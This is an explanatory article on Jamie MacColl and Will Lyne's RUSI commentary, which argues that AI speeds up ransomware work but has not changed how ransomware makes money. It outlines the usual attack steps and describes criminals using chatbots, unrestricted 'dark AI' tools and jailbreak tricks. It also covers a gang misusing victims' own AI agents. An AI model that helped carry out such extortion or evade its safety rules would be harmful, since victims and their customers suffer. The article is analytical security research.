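# Jamie MacColl on how far AI strengthens cyber attackers

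## Who Jamie MacColl is and which claims about AI and hacking are in dispute

Jamie MacColl is a Senior Research Fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. He works mainly on ransomware, the crime in which attackers lock a victim's computer systems, steal the victim's data, or do both, and then demand payment. Security companies, AI developers and governments disagree about how much AI helps ransomware criminals. MacColl set out his position in *Beyond the Hype*, a RUSI commentary written with Will Lyne and published on 27 August 2026. They argue that AI makes some steps of a ransomware operation more productive but has not changed how ransomware makes money, and that its effects may appear first in the use of data that criminals have already stolen. The commentary covers crime for profit and excludes state hackers, who break into systems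 for a government, usually to spy or disrupt.

MacColl holds a degree in War Studies from King's College London and a master's from Cambridge, where he studied British policy towards Russia since the Cold War. Before RUSI he worked at Orpheus Cyber, a threat intelligence company, where he assessed risks for public and private clients and managed research on how COVID-19 affected cyber threats. An older RUSI staff page, *Jamie MacColl*, lists cyber insurance among his projects and mentions that he plays in the band Bombay Bicycle Club. His later research covers ransomware, the harm it does, and the dealings between hostile states and criminals. According to the notes for RUSI's podcast episode *Ep.110 Ransomware in our age of Disorder with Jamie MacColl*, he has given evidence on ransomware more than once to the British parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy. He also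 represents RUSI at the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group of more than 80 countries.

Lyne is a police cybercrime chief. At the National Crime Agency (NCA), which deals with serious and organised crime in Britain, he worked on the operation that disrupted the ransomware group LockBit in 2024. A University of Cambridge profile from his NCA years describes him as head of intelligence at the agency's cybercrime unit, which he joined in 2013. From 2016 to 2020 he was a liaison officer with the FBI's Cyber Division in Washington. He also began a part-time PhD on the British response to ransomware. So both authors know the crime from cases and from its finances. Their commentary draws on the history of criminal groups and contains no tests of AI models.

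### How a ransomware attack runs

An attack begins with access, a working foothold in the victim's network. Attackers get it by logging in with a stolen password, by phishing (tricking an employee into giving up a password or opening a malicious file), or by exploiting a vulnerability, a flaw in software. How often they use each route varies from year to year. For *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the security company Sophos surveyed 2,158 IT and cybersecurity leaders at organisations hit by ransomware in the past year. It found that exploited vulnerabilities, the most common root cause for the previous three years, no longer ranked first. Some attackers instead buy verified access from initial access brokers, who often let buyers test the logins before paying, according to the trade publication MSSP Alert.

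Slides by the security company Halcyon (2026) list the usual steps after a break-in, in order. The attacker tries to gain administrator privileges, uses the victim's own administrative tools to avoid notice, switches off intrusion-detection software, and targets the backups. The attacker then steals data, encrypts systems, or both. Demanding money for not publishing or selling stolen data is called data extortion, and it works even on a victim with perfect backups.

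The attackers then make their demand and negotiate, usually over a private chat, while the victim faces the threat of publication. If the victim pays, the group receives cryptocurrency, which it has to launder into money it can spend.

Different people often do these jobs. A core group typically writes the malicious software, runs the site where it publishes stolen data, and manages the brand. Affiliates, who are roughly contractors, carry out the break-ins and take a share of the ransom. Brokers supply access, and others handle negotiation or laundering. MacColl and Lyne say this specialisation helped make ransomware profitable. It also keeps the market crowded. The incident response firm S-RM dealt with 67 distinct ransomware groups in 2025, up from 58 the year before, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026).

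### What "uplift" can mean

Researchers who study the misuse of AI use the term "uplift" for the extent to which AI helps attackers do more, or do it more cheaply and quickly. The term covers three effects that are easy to confuse.

- **More people can attack.** Someone who could not have written malicious software or found their way around a corporate network now manages it with a chatbot's help.
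- **The same people work faster.** An experienced affiliate drafts phishing emails in good English within minutes, or fixes a broken script in an hour instead of a day.
- **Attacks become possible that were impossible before.** One person might extort hundreds of companies at once, because AI agents (language models connected to tools, which carry out long tasks with little human direction) do the work of a large staff.

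Evidence for one of these effects is not always evidence for another. If a gang's leaked chats show its members asking ChatGPT for help with code, they are probably saving time, but the chats are not evidence about newcomers. A rise in the number of gangs doesn't prove that newcomers are arriving either, because a gang that splits in two adds to the count without adding any criminals. The security company Quorum Cyber, in findings that the trade body ScotlandIS published, put the increase in newly formed ransomware groups at 30% in the year to October 2025, but MacColl and Lyne note that many cybercrime groups have fragmented in the past couple of years.

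MacColl and Lyne write about productivity, meaning the same people working faster, and about the business model, meaning how a group chooses victims, divides the work, gets its money and cashes out. They do not use the word "uplift". Their thesis is narrower than a denial that AI helps criminals, because a gang could do every step in half the time and still run the same business.

### The claims that MacColl and Lyne reject

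The commentary responds to predictions that its authors attribute to "cyber security marketers". One is that AI will greatly lower the barrier to entry for would-be criminals. Quorum Cyber's report, a typical example, describes barriers to entry as "collapsing" and says "even modestly skilled criminals" have abilities that only elite operators used to have. In the terms above, the claim is that AI lets more people attack.

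Another prediction is that criminals will build autonomous ransomware and overwhelm defenders on a scale nobody thought possible. Some people say autonomous attacks are already here, including a former White House cyber chief whose warning ran in an October 2026 CBS News story on ransomware. MacColl and Lyne do not dismiss the idea altogether, but they see limited evidence that ransomware groups are using AI successfully in this way. They expect AI to augment existing operations in the near term.

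The last prediction concerns software flaws, which AI tools such as Anthropic's model Mythos can find. Some people fear a flood of newly found flaws, a "vulnpocalypse", that would give criminals many new victims. Sophos takes a more moderate view in a comment in IT-Online. The company says attackers most often get in through stolen and compromised accounts today, but predicts that unguarded open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will give them a growing advantage in finding and exploiting flaws. MacColl and Lyne doubt that a flood of new flaws would much change the number of ransomware victims, because they think criminals already have all the access they can use.

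People outside marketing make such predictions too. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reported that more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had warned in a 2026 open letter that hospitals, technology firms and other companies could soon be at risk from AI-enabled attacks. AI laboratories also have products to sell, but they can see what their unreleased models can do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has nothing to sell, forecasts that AI will "almost certainly" make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and expects the biggest development to be in finding vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them. The forecast about efficiency is consistent with MacColl and Lyne's view, but the one about vulnerabilities is harder to reconcile with it, unless finding more flaws does not lead to more ransomware.

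### The 80% figure

Headline statistics are a major reason the debate is heated. Two of them, neither of which appears in the commentary, show that a large percentage can mean little.

Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, wrote that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024 (2,272 of 2,811, or 80.83%). They reached this figure by listing 29 hackers and hacking groups that they regarded as AI users, then counting every recorded attack by eight ransomware gangs on the list, whether or not AI had played any part in it.

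Siegel and colleagues present 2,811 as the total of all recorded ransomware events, but it is also exactly the sum of the 2024 figures in their table of the top ten "AI-associated" gangs. Those ten are the eight gangs already counted plus Play, with 340 attacks, and Medusa, with 199. So the 80.83% appears to be the eight gangs' share of the ten gangs' attacks, and it would be the same if none of the gangs had used AI.

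The paper also gives little evidence for the label "AI-enabled". For LockBit, which accounts for 815 of the attacks, it cites a general overview of the gang by the American cybersecurity agency CISA. For Akira, with 314, it cites a web article whose title describes the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a prediction about the year after the attacks in the count. Elsewhere the paper gives WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. The evidence is better for FunkSec, which analysts think probably used generative AI to help develop its ransomware, but that gang accounts for only 74 attacks, under 3% of the total.

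The number still spread. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on a security news site, that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks. Specialists then criticised the paper. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who responds to incidents for a living, called it "absolutely ridiculous". He objected that it claimed, without evidence, that almost every major ransomware group was using AI, which he knew to be untrue because he monitors many of them. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, wrote that he laughed at the title and then laughed harder at the methodology. MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note saying that an update was under way (TechRadar, *Well, that is awkward*, 2025). Siegel promised a new version and restated the main points more modestly, saying that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that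 companies can prepare.

A later critique, Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet*, identifies the underlying mistake as assuming that a group known to have used AI for anything also used it to create its malware. The leading gangs write their own code and are good at it. Beaumont went further. "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing," he wrote in a passage quoted by the blog Pixel Envy. He pointed to data from incident responders, who keep finding that attackers get in the same old ways, through stolen passwords and unpatched devices at the edge of the network. That data is good evidence of how attackers get in but weaker evidence about the rest of an operation, because an investigator who finds a stolen password cannot tell whether the thief later used a chatbot to sort the files or draft the ransom demand.

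### The 84% figure

CBS News reported a similar number in October 2026, in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. The number comes from the *Ransomware Risk Report*, a survey by Semperis, which sells protection for login and identity systems. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*, the survey sampled 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

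"Linked" is a broad word here. Semperis describes the 84% as attacks that "weaponized AI in some way". It also reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack, and that 44% said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. Those figures add up to 84%, though Semperis does not say it calculated the total that way. The headline figure covers two different situations. In one, criminals use AI as a tool. In the other, they abuse an AI system the victim has installed, as they might abuse a badly configured mail server. The second is a real and growing problem for defenders, but it does not necessarily mean that AI has made attackers more capable.

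The sources also differ on whether the 84% is a share of victims or of attacks. The opening sentence of the CBS story refers to 84% of surveyed victims, while the headline and Semperis refer to 84% of attacks. The two shares could differ widely, because 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. If AI was used in one of four attacks on a company, the company would count towards the share of victims, but only one of its four attacks would count towards the share of attacks.

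It is also unclear how the respondents would know. A victim can see that an intruder misused the company's own chatbot, but can mostly only guess whether a phishing email came from a language model or a fluent human. The sample may be unusual too. In the Semperis survey, 59% of organisations paid the ransom, whereas Sim's *24% of Ransomware Victims End Up Paying Out* reports 24% for 2025, based on roughly 800 incidents handled by S-RM. The figures could both be right, and S-RM's clients are also a selected group, but a gap that wide is a reason not to treat either sample as representative of ransomware in general.

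Another survey of victims came closer to addressing uplift, because it covered AI's effect on the attack and not only its presence. Palmer (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, reports that two-thirds of them said AI had made the attack on them more effective. But each victim saw only the attack that happened, and could not know how the same gang would have done without AI.

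## Why MacColl thinks AI has not changed how ransomware makes money

MacColl and Lyne make an economic argument in the RUSI commentary. None of its premises is about how capable AI models are, so a better model would not be enough by itself to refute it. The steps of the argument are roughly as follows.

1. Criminals want profit. They stick with methods that work, and they innovate only to raise profits or to restore profits that have fallen.
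2. Ransomware became a big business mainly because criminals organised themselves better, not because they had new technology.
3. Security is poor almost everywhere, so criminals have a practically unlimited supply of potential victims, and access does not limit their income.
4. AI tools that find software flaws would mostly give criminals more access.
5. Such tools are therefore unlikely to change the number of ransomware victims much.

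On the first step, MacColl and Lyne compare criminal groups to badly run tech startups. A group whose phishing emails work keeps sending them, and it sees no reason to redesign malware that still gets into networks. Most criminals copy methods that have already made money for others. Lyne said much the same at a trade conference, according to ITPro's *Ransomware cartels are fragmenting into volatile splinter groups* (2026). In that account, criminals change their methods when they are "systematically earning less money" or when they see a chance to earn more, so a gang with a steady income could still change for the second reason.

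### Six changes that made ransomware pay

Early attempts at extortion by computer earned little. The gangs that turned ransomware into a major crime in the late 2010s relied on many techniques that banking malware had used for nearly a decade. MacColl and Lyne credit six other changes:

- Gangs moved from individuals to organisations, which could afford larger ransoms.
- People began running each attack by hand, and chose what to steal and how much to demand to suit the victim.
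- Criminals specialised in parts of the work and sold their services to one another.
- Some groups organised themselves like companies, which helped them grow.
- Cryptocurrency gave them a cheap and reliable way to cash out.
- Gangs built brands, both to become notorious and to persuade victims that they would keep their side of a deal.

Other research supports the points about organisation. In *Inside ransomware groups*, Phipps and Nurse (2026) analysed more than 500 sources on the gangs Conti, LockBit and BlackCat. They found that all three ran like businesses, worked on their brands and rented their ransomware to affiliates. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency reported in a 2023 white paper, *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, that some criminal groups offer holiday and sick pay.

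Cryptocurrency fits the argument less well, because it is a technology. Lyne told the conference that before cryptocurrency, criminals lost up to 75% of their profits to networks of money mules, people who move stolen money through their own accounts. The NCSC and NCA trace the viable form of ransomware to CryptoLocker, a 2013 program that combined strong encryption with cryptocurrency payments. So in at least one case, criminals adopted a technology that others had built, and it removed a limit on their income.

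### Whether criminals are short of victims

The claim that access is plentiful is well supported. According to the NCSC and NCA, criminals gain most of their access opportunistically. They collect it in bulk and later pick out the victims that look suitable for ransomware, and only a small share of victims end up paying. In The Times' *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025), MacColl similarly called ransomware "largely an opportunistic crime".

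A few months before the commentary, MacColl put more weight on access in an interview for The Record's *New criminal service plans to monetize data stolen by ransomware gangs*. MacColl said ransomware is about "achieving scale and having access to enough victims", and that a gang that succeeds 20% of the time can still make tens of millions of dollars. The two statements are compatible if gangs need access to many victims and already have it. But access brokers can still charge for access, which suggests that good access, at least, is limited. A login at a rich company with weak backups is worth far more than one at a small shop.

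MacColl and Lyne's main example is the gang Cl0p's attack on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. In May 2023, Cl0p exploited a zero-day (a flaw the maker had not yet fixed) in MOVEit and compromised data relating to more than a thousand victims. Cl0p stole data but encrypted nothing. MacColl and Lyne see signs that the gang struggled to manage so many victims at once.

People responding to the attack thought so too. In Computer Weekly's *One month after MOVEit*, Charles Carmakal of the incident response company Mandiant described Cl0p as a small team that had overwhelmed itself and was making mistakes. Cl0p had also told victims to contact it, whereas gangs normally contact their victims. Christopher Budd of Sophos compared it to a helpdesk swamped over the holidays. Both men were judging from outside, but the gang's odd behaviour fits their explanation.

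The campaign still seems to have been very profitable. Coveware, a company that helps ransomware victims respond, estimated in *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023) that Cl0p might earn $75 million to $100 million from it. Very few victims tried to negotiate, and nearly all the money would come from a handful who paid very large sums. Access to a thousand victims was valuable because a few of them were both rich and willing to pay.

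More staff might not have earned Cl0p much more. Coveware instead says that so few victims paid because paying to keep stolen data from spreading barely benefits them. It also says Cl0p raised its demands because fewer victims of data theft were paying, which is a good example of criminals changing their methods when returns fall.

### What doubling access does to income

Coveware calculates a gang's expected return by multiplying, for each attack, the chance of payment by the likely amount, and adding up the results. To capture MacColl and Lyne's point, the calculation also needs a ceiling on the number of victims a crew can deal with:

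income = victims handled × share who pay × average payment

The number of victims a ransomware crew handles is the smaller of the number it can reach and the number it can process. Processing means everything after access: exploring the network, stealing or locking data, negotiating, and collecting the money.

In an invented example, one victim in five pays and the average payment is $500,000, so attackers make an average of $100,000 per victim handled.

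| Situation | Victims within reach | Victims the crew can process | Victims handled | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing is the limit | 200 | 50 | 50 | $5 million |
| The same crew with double the access | 400 | 50 | 50 | $5 million |
| Access is the limit | 20 | 50 | 20 | $2 million |
| The same crew with double the access | 40 | 50 | 40 | $4 million |
| The crew from the first row with double the processing | 200 | 100 | 100 | $10 million |

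MacColl and Lyne believe that processing limits a ransomware crew's income, in which case doubling the crew's access would earn it nothing extra. If access were the limit instead, doubling it would double the crew's income.

The example leaves out two ways extra access could help even a busy crew. A crew that can choose from 400 victims instead of 200 can pick richer ones. If that raises the average payment to $750,000, the same 50 victims bring in $7.5 million. Something like this may have happened with MOVEit. Cheaper access also raises profit without raising income. Coveware describes a gang that pays $500,000 for a zero-day and then spends four weeks working through the network by hand. A gang that found the flaw cheaply with AI would keep most of that $500,000.

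The last row of the table matters most for the wider debate. If Cl0p had too few people to handle all its victims, then AI that helps a crew process victims could greatly raise its income, even though AI that finds more flaws would not. MacColl and Lyne partly accept this, since they expect AI to matter first in the use of stolen data, after a crew has gained access.

### What criminals have used AI for so far

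MacColl and Lyne say that most observed use of AI is mundane, citing a leak from the ransomware gang BlackBasta. In February 2025 someone published more than 200,000 of the gang's internal messages, written between September 2023 and September 2024. According to the commentary, gang members discussed using ChatGPT for phishing, for debugging tools that keep the gang inside a network, and for checking stolen email addresses.

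*Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks*, by the security company Trellix, gives more examples. One gang member, who had accidentally alerted an employee to a break-in, used ChatGPT to write a message passing it off as a routine network check. A developer got help from ChatGPT with an error in a program. The leader told a programmer to use ChatGPT to rewrite malware in another programming language after security software had started to detect it. The gang's negotiator was automating the collection of contact details for victim companies. The gang already did all of these jobs. The messages stop in September 2024, so they don't show how gangs use more recent AI agents.

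A much larger study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), looked at ordinary cybercriminals. It used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. The researchers, from Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having an AI write software from plain-language requests). That left 97,895 discussion threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025.

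Software sorted the threads into 122 topics, and the researchers picked out 11 about AI. None of the 11 drew more than 100 new threads in any month. The researchers analysed 3,203 threads by hand. They chose 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and a language model flagged the other 2,603 as being about AI-assisted coding. About a fifth of those were irrelevant. The researchers warn that relying on the model's selection alone would have been badly misleading, because it made a fairly rare subject look common.

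They found that AI coding tools mostly saved time for people who could already program. Beginners gained little from them and did better with ready-made scripts from the forums. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability. "Dark AI" chatbots, sold as having no safety restrictions, caused a lot of excitement, but there was little sign that anyone found them useful. The apparent developers of one admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. From late 2024, forum members complained that tricks for getting round the safety rules of mainstream chatbots usually stopped working within days or a week.

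AI was more useful in businesses that already depended on volume, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using AI to expand ransomware operations, or of using AI agents for the routine work of a criminal business, such as setting up servers or cashing out. Their explanation, which is close to MacColl and Lyne's, is that a lack of technical skill was not the main obstacle for most cybercriminals, so help with coding did not change much.

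The study's main weakness is that it covers only forums anyone can join. It leaves out invitation-only groups and the larger gangs, which matter most for ransomware, and people who have found a profitable use for AI have a reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that a really useful method would normally lead to a trade in tools and guides, and they found no such trade. That is a fair argument about the forums, but it is weaker for a gang like BlackBasta, which had its own programmers and no need to buy or sell tips in public.

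The data also end in 2025, and the researchers accept that a major innovation could appear in 2026. In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals, study finds*, Collier advised industry "don't panic yet" and was more worried about companies and members of the public installing poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little skill.

### How far the history supports the forecast

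MacColl and Lyne limit their forecast to the "short- to medium-term future", without saying how many years that is. They write that criminals will go on experimenting with AI agents but are unlikely to adopt them widely unless existing methods become significantly less profitable. They point out that even in JADEPUFFER, a recent case of ransomware run partly by an AI agent, a human chose the targets and oversaw the attack.

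They do not say how large a fall would be enough. Google Cloud notes that, according to public reporting, both payment rates and average demands have already fallen.

The condition is also stricter than their own account of why criminals innovate, which allows for innovation that simply increases profit. An attack that encrypts a company's systems takes several skilled people, who Coveware points out have to split the ransom. If an AI agent could do the work of three members of a five-person crew, the other two could keep much more of the same ransom, so they would have a good reason to use it even in a year when ransomware was paying well. Their decision would depend on the agent's reliability and running costs, neither of which depends on a fall in profits.

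The history is a weaker guide to this possibility than to the effect of finding more flaws. Running attacks by hand, specialising and organising like a company are ways of arranging human labour, and they succeeded because a large attack usually takes more work and more kinds of skill than one person can supply. AI that supplied some of that labour would change the conditions that made those arrangements worthwhile.

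There are signs that labour is scarce. In the BlackBasta messages that Trellix analysed, the gang's leader says they needed a year to develop a replacement for Qakbot, a malicious program they had relied on, because the new programmer was not as good as Qakbot's. Coveware describes gangs that automatically attack common storage devices and set a low fixed ransom, usually refusing to negotiate because negotiators cost money. A cheap AI negotiator might let these gangs charge each victim what it could afford, which would change the business model and not just speed it up.

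Hughes and colleagues describe an extreme possibility, a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that would let one person automate most of what separate criminal services do now. They treat it as hypothetical and found only "glimmers" of it. MacColl and Lyne say the idea of AI loosening organisational limits "should not be dismissed".

Cryptocurrency is probably the best precedent, and it supports MacColl and Lyne on timing. CryptoLocker was using it in 2013, but the NCSC and NCA date the shift towards larger organisations to 2018. Criminals took about five years to build a much bigger business around cryptocurrency. AI could spread faster, because legitimate companies are already building tools for customer service, translation and project management that a gang could use with few changes.

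Even with more labour, a gang would still have to launder the money, find victims willing to pay and avoid drawing too much attention. Budd told Computer Weekly during the MOVEit campaign that ransomware gangs can be so successful that they provoke a stronger response than they want.

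## Where MacColl expects AI to matter first: the use of stolen data

If criminals already have more access than they can use, AI should help them most with the work that comes after they break in. MacColl and Lyne think much of that work concerns stolen data. In the RUSI commentary, they describe gangs that use scripts to copy entire databases and end up with vast stores of unsorted files. Some of these files contain valuable designs or personal records, but the gangs lack the staff, the knowledge and often the English to find them.

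In *Leak Bazaar*, a post for the security company Flare, Harper (2026) writes that a haul of stolen data contains system files, duplicates, outdated records and broken exports. Sensitive financial records are often in exports from business software such as SAP or Oracle, and these exports are hard to read without rebuilding the system they came from.

A language model could do much of the sorting. It can summarise thousands of contracts and emails in English, work out how a database's tables relate, write queries to join them, and draft a message to the victim. It will make mistakes, but a criminal needs only a few damaging finds and can check those against the files.

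Better use of data would raise two of the three terms in the income formula, the share of victims who pay and the average payment. A company that might ignore a vague threat may pay once the gang shows exactly what it holds, and a gang that knows what the files are worth can hold out for more. In the earlier invented example, the crew earned $5 million from 50 victims. If one in four of them paid instead of one in five, and the average payment rose from $500,000 to $600,000, the crew would earn $7.5 million. Selling the data would add income that the formula leaves out, because the gang could sell files stolen from victims who refused to pay.

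### Pressure in negotiation

MacColl and Lyne's example of AI in negotiation is FulcrumSec, a data extortion group that emerged in autumn 2025. It uses exposed or stolen passwords and keys to get into companies' cloud storage, and copies what it finds without encrypting anything.

GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) describes a negotiation in which FulcrumSec explained to a victim, step by step, how to link its customers' records across several databases. Some tables held customers' identification numbers in plain text, next to a key that also appeared in dozens of other tables. One query on that key retrieved a customer's driving licence, bank account or email address. Other tables held the numbers only as hashes, scrambled values that cannot be directly reversed. But the numbers were so short that a computer could hash every possible one within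 minutes and look up the matches. Elsewhere the victim had only shifted each character by a fixed amount, which a one-line script undoes.

Gangs commonly set their demands using company data from services such as Crunchbase and ZoomInfo. FulcrumSec could instead justify its demand by pointing to the stolen records, and GuidePoint says this gave the gang little reason to back down.

GuidePoint did not see the AI at work and cannot say which model it was. It infers that the group used AI because the analysis was more complex than the group's usual work, the English was unusually precise, and the negotiation was too short for people to untangle the databases. Each reason has a weakness. According to Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software and hacking groups, FulcrumSec claims to spend months analysing stolen data before it contacts a victim, so the length of the negotiation may not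 matter. GuidePoint also notes that the group sometimes uses British spelling and may include English speakers. In the message, which GuidePoint re-created, FulcrumSec calls the linking "trivial", although it had an obvious motive to embarrass the victim.

The group's own boasts are consistent with GuidePoint's assessment. Uren (2026), in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, reports that after breaking into the technology company Avnet in October 2025, FulcrumSec claimed to have paid for ChatGPT with an OpenAI key stolen from Avnet and used it to summarise Avnet's data. FulcrumSec also gave the malware researchers vx-underground a finished report on the breach, with a breakdown of the files. The group probably uses AI to analyse what it steals, but it is less certain how much AI contributed to the negotiation that GuidePoint describes.

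GuidePoint's other example is DragonForce, a ransomware group that tells victims it has lawyers on staff who understand the victims' legal exposure. GuidePoint considers this almost certainly false and believes the "lawyer" is a language model. The group needs only plausible legal text for this bluff, not an analysis of the stolen files, so the example is weak evidence that AI is easing the bottleneck MacColl and Lyne describe.

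### The Novo Nordisk case

In June 2026 FulcrumSec tried to extort Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Wegovy and Ozempic. The company confirmed that intruders had entered a limited number of its internal systems and copied data, including data on clinical trial participants.

Most other details come only from FulcrumSec. It claimed to have spent more than two months in the company's networks and taken 1.3 terabytes of data in 700,717 files, including material on five undisclosed drug programmes. It said a team of AI agents had analysed private AI models that it found among the files, and that the stolen data could save a competitor three to five years of development. It first demanded $25 million. The Straits Times' *Novo Nordisk hack claims $32m extortion attempt* (2026), whose headline gives the demand in Singapore dollars, reported that Reuters could not immediately verify the data the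 group posted. Thomas Willkan of the security company Lab-1, who tracks FulcrumSec, told Reuters that the group's claims are usually "quite legit".

The estimate of three to five years shows both the appeal and the limits of this use of AI. A small criminal group could put a value on pharmaceutical research that it would otherwise struggle to understand. But FulcrumSec had good reason to exaggerate that value, and Novo Nordisk was far better placed to judge it.

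FulcrumSec says Novo Nordisk refused to pay. Information Age's *Ozempic maker Novo Nordisk hit with US$25m ransom* reports that the group then published 264 gigabytes of data. FulcrumSec had said it was exploring private sales, but it told Reuters that it preferred to publish because doing so puts more pressure on future victims to pay. Paubox's *Fulcrumsec leaks Novo Nordisk's alleged AI and ML ecosystem* describes a later release, which the group says contains 30 AI models and 70 datasets. FulcrumSec claimed that Chinese buyers had shown "a good deal of interest" but that it had decided to give the data away.

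So the group's most prominent use of AI on stolen files apparently earned it nothing from the victim or from buyers. One refusal is weak evidence about payment rates, and carrying out a threat in public may frighten the next company into paying. Uren writes that FulcrumSec and DragonForce sometimes get paid, but gives no figures. MacColl and Lyne think that if the method raises payment rates and amounts, some criminals could specialise in analysing stolen data and sell that work to others as a service.

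### What payments to the big gangs show

GuidePoint also counted ransom payments to two of the largest gangs, using information from TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to Akira | 78, over $42 million in total | 39, $8.7 million in total |
| Payments to Qilin | 65, $26.8 million in total | 43, $19.9 million in total |
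| Victims listed on Qilin's leak site | 326 | 659 |

Qilin received about 20 payments for every 100 victims it listed in the first half of 2025, and fewer than 7 a year later. Gangs often leave paying victims off their sites, so this is not a true payment rate. GuidePoint does not link either gang to AI analysis of stolen data, so the figures cannot show whether the method works. They do suggest that ordinary extortion is becoming less rewarding for these gangs, which is when MacColl and Lyne expect criminals to look for something new.

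The Akira figures are a problem for MacColl and Lyne's claim that access is not a limit. GuidePoint attributes much of Akira's success in 2025 to a single flaw in SonicWall network devices, which let the gang into hundreds of organisations. Without another such flaw, Akira's income collapsed. GuidePoint concludes that access is "the short-term determinant of ransomware payment volume". Qilin fits the commentary better, since it listed twice as many victims and made less money.

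### Resale and Leak Bazaar

MacColl and Lyne also expect criminals to make money from stolen data after the original attack. Gangs have built up a huge stock of it, especially since about 2022, when stealing data as well as encrypting it became normal. They have probably kept it. When the NCA disrupted LockBit in 2024, it found that the gang still held data stolen from victims who had paid.

Lyne, who worked on that operation, told The Record that this shows criminals know the data has value. It could also mean they saw no reason to delete it, since storage is cheap, according to the commentary. Some of the data will have lost its value anyway. A company's unpublished results, for example, are useful to a trader only until the company publishes them.

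The commentary's example of a resale business is Leak Bazaar. On 25 March 2026 a user called Snow advertised it on TierOne, a Russian-speaking criminal forum. The advert, as Harper describes it, offers to prepare data from failed ransom negotiations for sale. Software removes system files, analyses text with machine learning and turns database exports into spreadsheets, and human analysts check the results. The service then sorts the material by likely buyer, with financial reports for traders, research for competitors, and personal data for other criminals.

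The gang that supplies the data gets 70% of the proceeds and Leak Bazaar keeps 30%. A buyer can pay full price for sole ownership, or half price for data that others can buy too, so selling a file to three or more buyers earns more than selling it exclusively. Leak Bazaar asks for at least 100 gigabytes of unpublished data, mostly in English, from companies with revenue above $10 million. It also offers to advise on negotiations with victims. Harper warns that Snow may be overselling the technology.

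Criminals were selling stolen data long before Leak Bazaar. The security company Rapid7 describes ransomware groups that auction stolen data when negotiations fail, and sometimes sell only the part that suits a buyer's interests or budget. Leak Bazaar added the promise to process other gangs' data on a large scale.

Leak Bazaar attracted some material, but there is little sign that it became a lasting business. Ransomware.live's *Leakbazaar*, a page on a site that tracks extortion groups, lists nine victims, all of which appeared on 10 May 2026. The tracker had found no more by mid-November. When it last checked Leak Bazaar's site, on 22 August, the site was offline. MacColl and Lyne published their commentary five days later. The security company WatchGuard's *Leak Bazaar* still labels the service active, but also lists only nine victims.

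The sums are small. WatchGuard gives an amount for each victim, ranging from $7,000 to $100,000, and the total is $307,000. Even if someone had paid them all in full, that would be less than the average ransom Qilin received in the first half of 2026, which GuidePoint puts at $463,000.

One listing, copied in Ransomware.live's *Intuitive Machines*, shows the sales model in use. It offers 70 gigabytes of data attributed to Intuitive Machines, an American space company, in nine separately priced categories. "Confidential data" costs $20,000 for a sole buyer, or $10,000 per buyer if it is sold to several. Quarterly reports, which the advert had presented as valuable to traders, cost only $500.

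Neither tracker records a completed sale, and it is unclear whether SnowTeam, the group behind the service, stole the data itself or got it from other gangs. The attacks are estimated to have taken place between 13 April and 9 May 2026, after the advert appeared. If those dates are right, Leak Bazaar was offering newly stolen data and had not yet offered the older data that worries MacColl and Lyne.

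### What MacColl said in the spring

MacColl was more sceptical about this kind of business when The Record asked about Leak Bazaar in spring 2026. MacColl did not see "huge criminal monetization risks from personal data" and said attackers cared much more about corporate data, which they could use for extortion or to get into other systems. Spending time on individual datasets "doesn't really fit with the operating model", which depends on volume. MacColl could see a significant market developing only if criminals' current ways of making money began to fail.

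Lyne was more worried, and thought better-sorted data could give gangs more leverage over companies, help other criminals commit fraud, or let them blackmail the people named in the files. The blackmail concerned Lyne most. But Lyne also asked why criminals would go to the trouble when easier money was available. Lyne did not expect this business model to take over, but said "it feels like it's coming."

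In August, MacColl and Lyne wrote that the use of stolen data offered the greatest scope for innovation in the short term, and that there was some emerging evidence of it. Much of this is compatible with what MacColl said in the spring. MacColl had said that attackers wanted data so they could use a company's secrets to press it for money. Forecasting where AI might matter first also doesn't imply that most gangs will use it, and the commentary still says that proven methods are more profitable.

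The division between corporate and personal data is less clear in practice. In the negotiation that GuidePoint describes, FulcrumSec used customers' personal records to pressure the company that held them. This tactic does not require a market in personal data or any contact with the customers. Selling such records may also not bring in much money. One Leak Bazaar listing offers a database of 167,303 patients, and WatchGuard gives a figure of $50,000 for the only healthcare victim. If that was the asking price, the records were offered at about 30 cents per patient.

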